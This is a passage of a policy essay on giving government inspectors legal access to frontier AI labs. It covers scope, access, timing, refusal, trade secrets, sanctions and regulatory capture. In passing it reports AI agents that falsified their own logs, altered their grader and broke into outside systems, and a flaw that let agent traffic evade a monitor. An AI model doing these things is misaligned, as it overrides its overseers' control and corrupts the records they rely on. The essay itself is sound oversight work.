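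Legislators could instead follow *Frontier AI Auditing*, which counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best model on a broad range of tests. That definition adjusts as models improve, but someone has to test every model to know whether the law applies. A threshold based on computing power or spending goes out of date, but a company can use its own records to check whether it has crossed it.

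Officials also need to know which companies to visit. Kwon and Casper explain that New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to file a statement with a state office before developing or operating a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. They point out that the statement identifies the companies but not the models they run internally. An access law could require a developer to register each large training run when it starts, and each model when staff begin to use it. The register would be short because few firms build these systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which favors private oversight over a new agency, observes that the small number of firms allows the government to keep track of them without a huge increase in staff.

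The law should also cover contractors. Drug law covers obstruction by an "agent" of the plant, and AI developers also rely on outsiders. When Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, another company had provided the environment they were running in.

### What inspectors may see

Legislators can list what an inspector may see or, as nuclear law does, tie the inspector's access to that of employees. The employee standard adapts better, but a developer that restricts a file to two executives could say that no ordinary employee sees it. The two approaches work better together, so the statute could list a minimum, such as weights, training records, agents' logs and test results, and also give inspectors whatever the company gives its own staff for similar work.

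Charnock and colleagues suggest comparing evaluators' access with that of employees who assess the same risks, or of senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended. Evaluators would also receive anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is.

Seeing the live system can help inspectors find flaws. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, it found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An inspector with only a written description of the monitor would probably have missed it.

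Access alone may not be enough. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, their depth of access to a model and the number of questions they could ask. Extra questions and computing power helped the auditors more than deeper access did when they estimated whether a model treated two groups differently. But deeper access was decisive for detecting that a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question.

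Most of the models in these experiments were tiny, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, so the results don't show how much computing power an inspector would need at a frontier lab. They do suggest that the statute should mention computing power. They also suggest that a developer with a good reason to withhold a model's inner workings might settle some disputes by offering more queries or computing power instead. That would be a bad trade if the inspector suspected the developer of faking answers.

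The law must also ensure that there are records for inspectors to see. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. It proposes that the system monitoring an agent should write the log, never the agent itself. Drug and mine laws already require companies to keep the records that inspectors check. An AI law would need the same duty, a minimum period for keeping logs and, as in nuclear law, a right to interview staff in private.

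### When they may come

Mine law sets a minimum number of visits, which no agency can cut to save money. Four visits a year might suit a mine, but an AI model can change every day. Suppose a developer updates an internal model every working day for a month, and each update raises its score on some test by 3 percent. No single update looks important, but 20 of them raise the score by about 80 percent. Kwon and Casper note that the EU's code of practice and the California and New York laws all rely on the developer to judge which changes matter. An access law could instead let an inspector return once further training reaches a set total.

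Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents. The idea of placing regulators permanently in developers' offices goes back at least to *From Principles to Rules* (2024). An agency with few staff could keep regulators permanently at the largest developers and make scheduled visits to the others.

Unannounced inspection also has a precedent in the EU, where national authorities that check products can enter business premises without notice, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). At a lab, surprise depends more on what the inspector asks for than on when she arrives. If the company already keeps complete logs, she can ask for those from a randomly chosen past day, and the company cannot go back and change what it did that day.

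The first inspection should come when internal use begins, because an inspection just before release is too late for a model that staff have used for months. Laws in California and New York both refer to a developer using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A clearer trigger would be the first time a model can run code on the company's working systems or carry out research without a person approving each step.

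The trigger for inspections after an incident also needs simple wording. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's law did not require the Hugging Face breach to be reported because it defines critical incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. An access law could let inspectors in whenever a model reaches a system that its developer has not authorised it to use. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If they had had to report the first signs, inspectors could have looked two months earlier, though they might have missed the significance too.

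### Who inspects

The main choice is whether government staff or private evaluators inspect the labs. Anthropic's draft bill uses private evaluators from a government register and lets labs pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. This prevents labs from paying a bonus for a good report, but evaluators could still hope that a good report will bring them repeat work.

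Rosenbacke and colleagues find that evaluators lack three things bank supervisors have: funding that the bank can't cut off, a known series of steps to take when the bank ignores a concern, and a power to act as the last of those steps. They propose that all developers pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to employ the inspectors. They would start with a contract, as American bankers did in the nineteenth century, when the New York clearing house examined its member banks and expelled those that failed.

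The clearing house could enforce its rules because banks needed to belong to it. Frontier developers don't depend on any comparable club, so a contract would last only as long as each company wanted it to. The right of entry should therefore belong to a public official, who could bring private experts, as the European Commission can when it evaluates a model. These experts would supply scarce skills without relying on the developer's goodwill.

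### What counts as refusal

The FDA divides refusal into delaying an inspection, denying it, limiting it and refusing to permit entry. An AI lab could do all four without physically locking inspectors out.

| FDA's term | Refusal at a frontier lab | A legitimate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Credentials arrive two weeks late, or the company deletes old logs while it "searches" for them | A standard security check that new employees also have to pass, or an agreed date for exporting a very large set of logs |
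| Denial | Managers say that an internal model doesn't exist, or switch it off for the visit | The company shut the model down after an incident, says so and keeps a copy |
| Limiting | The inspector gets a slowed or altered model, incomplete logs or staff whom managers have told what to say | She examines the weights on the company's machines and can't take a copy |
| Refusal to permit entry | Nobody answers the agency's demand or opens an account for the inspector | The company asks a judge to review the demand and obeys the ruling |

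An inspector can easily detect a slowed model if the demand sets a minimum speed, as the EU's can. An altered model is harder to detect. She could compare digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if even one weight does. If the fingerprint of the model she is testing matches the one in the logs of daily use, the weights are the same. The company could still have changed the instructions or filters around them, so she would have to check those separately.

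Coaching is the hardest conduct to define. A lawyer may prepare an engineer for an interview by explaining the process and reminding him to tell the truth. The law should make it an offence to tell him to hide something, punish him for what he said or require him to report back on the interview. An employee could choose to bring a lawyer, but the company should not be able to insist on sending its own.

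The gowning procedures that the FDA accepts in sterile areas are a good model for security limits on inspectors, because they already exist in writing and protect the product. A lab's security rule should likewise predate the inspection and apply to employees who do similar work. Even when a rule meets this test, the company should offer the inspector another way to get the information that the rule blocks. If the company forbids personal laptops, for example, it should lend her a company machine that can run her tests.

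A developer may also need more time. The European Commission's 2026 regulation allows a provider to request an extension before the deadline, with reasons, and the Commission considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. Such a rule would distinguish a company with a real technical problem from one that explains itself only after missing the deadline.

### Keeping the developer's secrets

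Other fields have found ways to show outsiders sensitive material without giving up control of it. In American patent cases, experts may read an opponent's source code on a secured computer, where the owner logs each inspection and nobody can remove a copy. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. Charnock and colleagues cite both examples. An AI inspector would sometimes need to do more than read, since testing a safeguard may mean retraining the model, but she could do that on an isolated copy inside the company.

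An inspector will also remember what she learns. The United States bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave their agency, from taking paid work with a bank they examined. An AI access law should extend this ban to the developer's competitors, who would gain most from what the inspector knows. A longer ban would protect secrets better but would make it harder to recruit people whom developers also want to hire.

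Software could do some of the inspecting. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an AI that would screen a developer's code and report to human inspectors only whether it found a violation. Inspectors would need to know that the right program had examined all the code and that nobody had manipulated it. Such a tool could help answer narrow questions, like whether a company trained a model it didn't register, but it could not help judge whether the company's safety tests were any good.

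Lawsuits can also expose secrets. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. If private litigants could obtain an inspector's notes in the same way, developers would have another reason to resist inspection. The statute could keep the notes out of private lawsuits but still let litigants obtain the company's own records, so accident victims would keep access to the evidence they can get today.

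Developers are likely to claim that inspection takes their property without compensation. xAI made that argument against a California law requiring general disclosures about training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secret, and xAI has appealed, according to Lawfare. An access law would let officials see far more than a general summary, so a developer could more easily identify a real secret, though inspectors would not publish it.

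### Thirty days without access

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €20 billion, all from models it sells, and has a newer model that only its staff use. An inspector asks to examine the newer model, and the company refuses for 30 days before giving in. The company's sales average €54.8 million a day, or about €1.64 billion over the 30 days. It spends €10 billion a year on research, and the newer model increases what that spending achieves by a quarter. Losing the model for 30 days would therefore cost the company about €205 million worth of research.

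The existing laws would produce very different results. The table treats a dollar as worth a euro.

| Rules modelled on | What the refusal leads to | Does internal use stop? | Cost of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug law, with a sales bar on the withheld model | The model becomes illegal to sell | No | Nothing |
| Drug law, with a sales bar on all the developer's models | Everything it sells becomes illegal to sell | No | Up to €1.64 billion in sales |
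| Nuclear law, with a licence for each model | Fines and suspension of the model's licence | Yes | About €205 million of research, plus up to $11.2 million for one continuing violation |
| Mine law | Fines, then a court order to admit the inspector | No | About $385,000 |
| EU AI Act | A fine, probably months later | No | Up to €600 million, if the Act covers the model |

The first row shows why a ban on sales fails here. The internal model is valuable because it speeds up research, and a law against selling it would not remove that benefit. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the same problem because it defines deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer".

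Extending the bar to everything the company sells would put strong pressure on the company, but it would also cut off every customer over a dispute about a model they have never used. Each extra week that inspectors took to finish would cost the company another €384 million. The bar would not penalize a developer that sells nothing.

The mine fines equal about ten minutes of the company's sales, but a judge could end the refusal well before the thirtieth day. The EU fine could be large, but the refusal would probably be over before the fine was imposed. Only the nuclear rule stops the conduct that worries the inspector, and it depends on a licence that US law doesn't require of AI labs.

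By day 30, engineers have also kept training the model, so the version the inspector finally sees may no longer behave like the one she asked for. Whatever sanction the law uses, it should require the developer to save a complete copy of the model and its logs as soon as it receives the demand. European competition officials similarly seal rooms to preserve evidence.

### Stopping a model that is never sold

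A *licence* to train or run frontier models would give the government the most control over developers. It would also require them to get permission for work they can now do freely, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) predicts challenges to AI licensing under the First Amendment and administrative law. Withdrawing a company-wide licence could be so damaging that officials would hesitate to do it, as they would with the licence for an essential medicine.

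A narrower *rule on internal deployment* could bar a developer from using any model it refuses to let officials inspect. This "use bar" would cover models that are not sold, which a sales bar does not reach. It would not affect customers, and it would take away what the company gains by refusing, which is more use of the model. It would be hard to enforce because customs officers cannot detect a model running inside a company. Officials would have to rely on logs, whistleblowers and heavy penalties for cheating.

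*Computing providers* could help a little, but duties on them couldn't replace a use bar. A cloud company knows how many chips a developer rents and could report unusually large customers, preserve its own records and cut off service if a court ordered it to. But it generally can't tell which model is running on the chips, and a developer that stopped using one model could use the same chips for other work. Cutting off the whole account could also shut down products that hospitals or banks rely on. Some developers own their data centres, so there is no outside provider to instruct.

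*Daily fines* are useful if they grow with the size of the company. EU competition fines can reach 5 percent of average daily turnover, so the company in the example would owe at most €2.74 million a day, or about €82 million after 30 days. The $1 million daily minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would come to $30 million over the same period. A company in a close race might pay either amount to keep using its best model for another month.

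A *court order* is the most proportionate remedy and the easiest to defend, and individual managers who disobey it can face contempt penalties. Applying for one does not by itself restrict the model before the judge rules.

These remedies work better in sequence. A law could give the developer two days to object and a judge three more to decide. Meanwhile, the company could keep using the model but would have to preserve the copy. If the company lost and still refused, the bar on using the model and the 5 percent daily fine would start on day six. By day 30 the company in the example would have gone 25 days without the model, at a cost of about €171 million in research, and would owe up to €68 million in fines. A company that lost and complied on day five would owe nothing. A wider suspension would remain available against a developer that also ignored the bar.

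The hearing would also satisfy the constitutional rule of precompliance review. The judge should ask whether the demand falls within the statute, whether it is reasonable and whether the company has offered an adequate alternative. She should not ask whether the model is dangerous, because the inspector can't prove that without access. Anthropic's draft bill sets that harder test for halting a model, with a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would be the only agency that could suspend internal use, and it would have to ask a judge. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, an inspector from any other agency could not rely on a use bar, so the two laws would have to be made compatible.

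### Honest disputes

Critics can fairly object that harsh penalties would force developers to accept bad demands. Drug makers may have to do so because a ban on sales can take effect before a judge has considered the dispute.

The five-day procedure largely answers it, and the short delay it adds to every contested case seems acceptable. If the company is hiding something, officials lose five days but still have the saved copy. If the company is right, an immediate bar on all its sales would have cost it about €274 million over the same five days, and a later apology would not win back its customers. The procedure would need an exception for emergencies, such as a model that is attacking outside systems, in which a judge could order an immediate stop and hear the company afterwards.

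### Inspectors who grow too close

Regulators sometimes adopt the outlook of the companies they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts while earning millions from the company, and the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing was allowed to check largely for itself before two crashes killed 346 people. Inspectors based at an AI lab could face a similar risk because they would mix every day with the people they were meant to scrutinize.

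The field is also small. Of the people credited on Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie report about California's law, one now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the state office that receives developers' reports. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, but people who regulate, study and build frontier AI will often have worked together or hope to.

A law can reduce the danger by paying inspectors from a common fund, rotating them among companies and requiring publication of how many demands each developer resisted, but it can't make officials use their powers. Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

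The Cato Institute (2026) worries about political pressure as well as capture. It complains that the government's current process took AI models off the market and then let them return without anyone knowing what had made them too dangerous. For example, export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two models from 12 June to 1 July 2026. This is a strong argument against letting officials approve models under secret standards, but a weaker one against an access law, which would penalize a company for refusing to show a model and would not decide whether the model was safe to sell. Officials could still harass a company they disliked with repeated inspections, so the law should fix the routine schedule and require written grounds for extra visits.

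Large developers may welcome some of this. OpenAI has backed a bill requiring independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That could reflect real concern or a belief that the company can tolerate the auditors. A company that supports audits may still oppose inspections by officials who can arrive uninvited.

### More people near the weights

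If 1,000 employees already have sensitive access, six inspectors increase the number of people a spy could bribe or hack by only 0.6 percent. Charnock and colleagues argue that inspectors under strict rules could be less likely than employees to carry secrets to a rival, because an employee may be free to join one. They also think on-site work can be safer than sending credentials over the internet to an evaluator's office.

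The larger danger is a government archive of every developer's models. The law can avoid this by keeping weights and raw logs on the companies' premises and letting the agency store only its findings. Those findings would still need protection, since a list of unfixed weaknesses at five labs would be useful to an attacker.

### Developers who leave

A developer might move its research to a country without inspections. The United States could still make access a condition of selling to American customers, as it does with foreign drug plants, but this would not affect a company that sold nothing there. Moving would be expensive, because a frontier developer needs a great deal of electricity, scarce chips and specialists willing to relocate. Export controls would give the United States some influence over the chips, but a wealthy government could still offer a developer the power, chips and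 staff it needed.

Voluntary access has a similar problem inside one country. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that invites evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that its secretive rivals avoid. A statute would remove that disadvantage against American rivals but not against foreign ones.

Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites, so even bitter rivals can accept inspection if it is mutual. But copies of a model are harder to count than missiles, and no such agreement exists for AI. For now, very strict rules could drive some work beyond legislators' reach, which is a reason to prefer a ban on using one withheld model to a licence that puts the whole company at risk.
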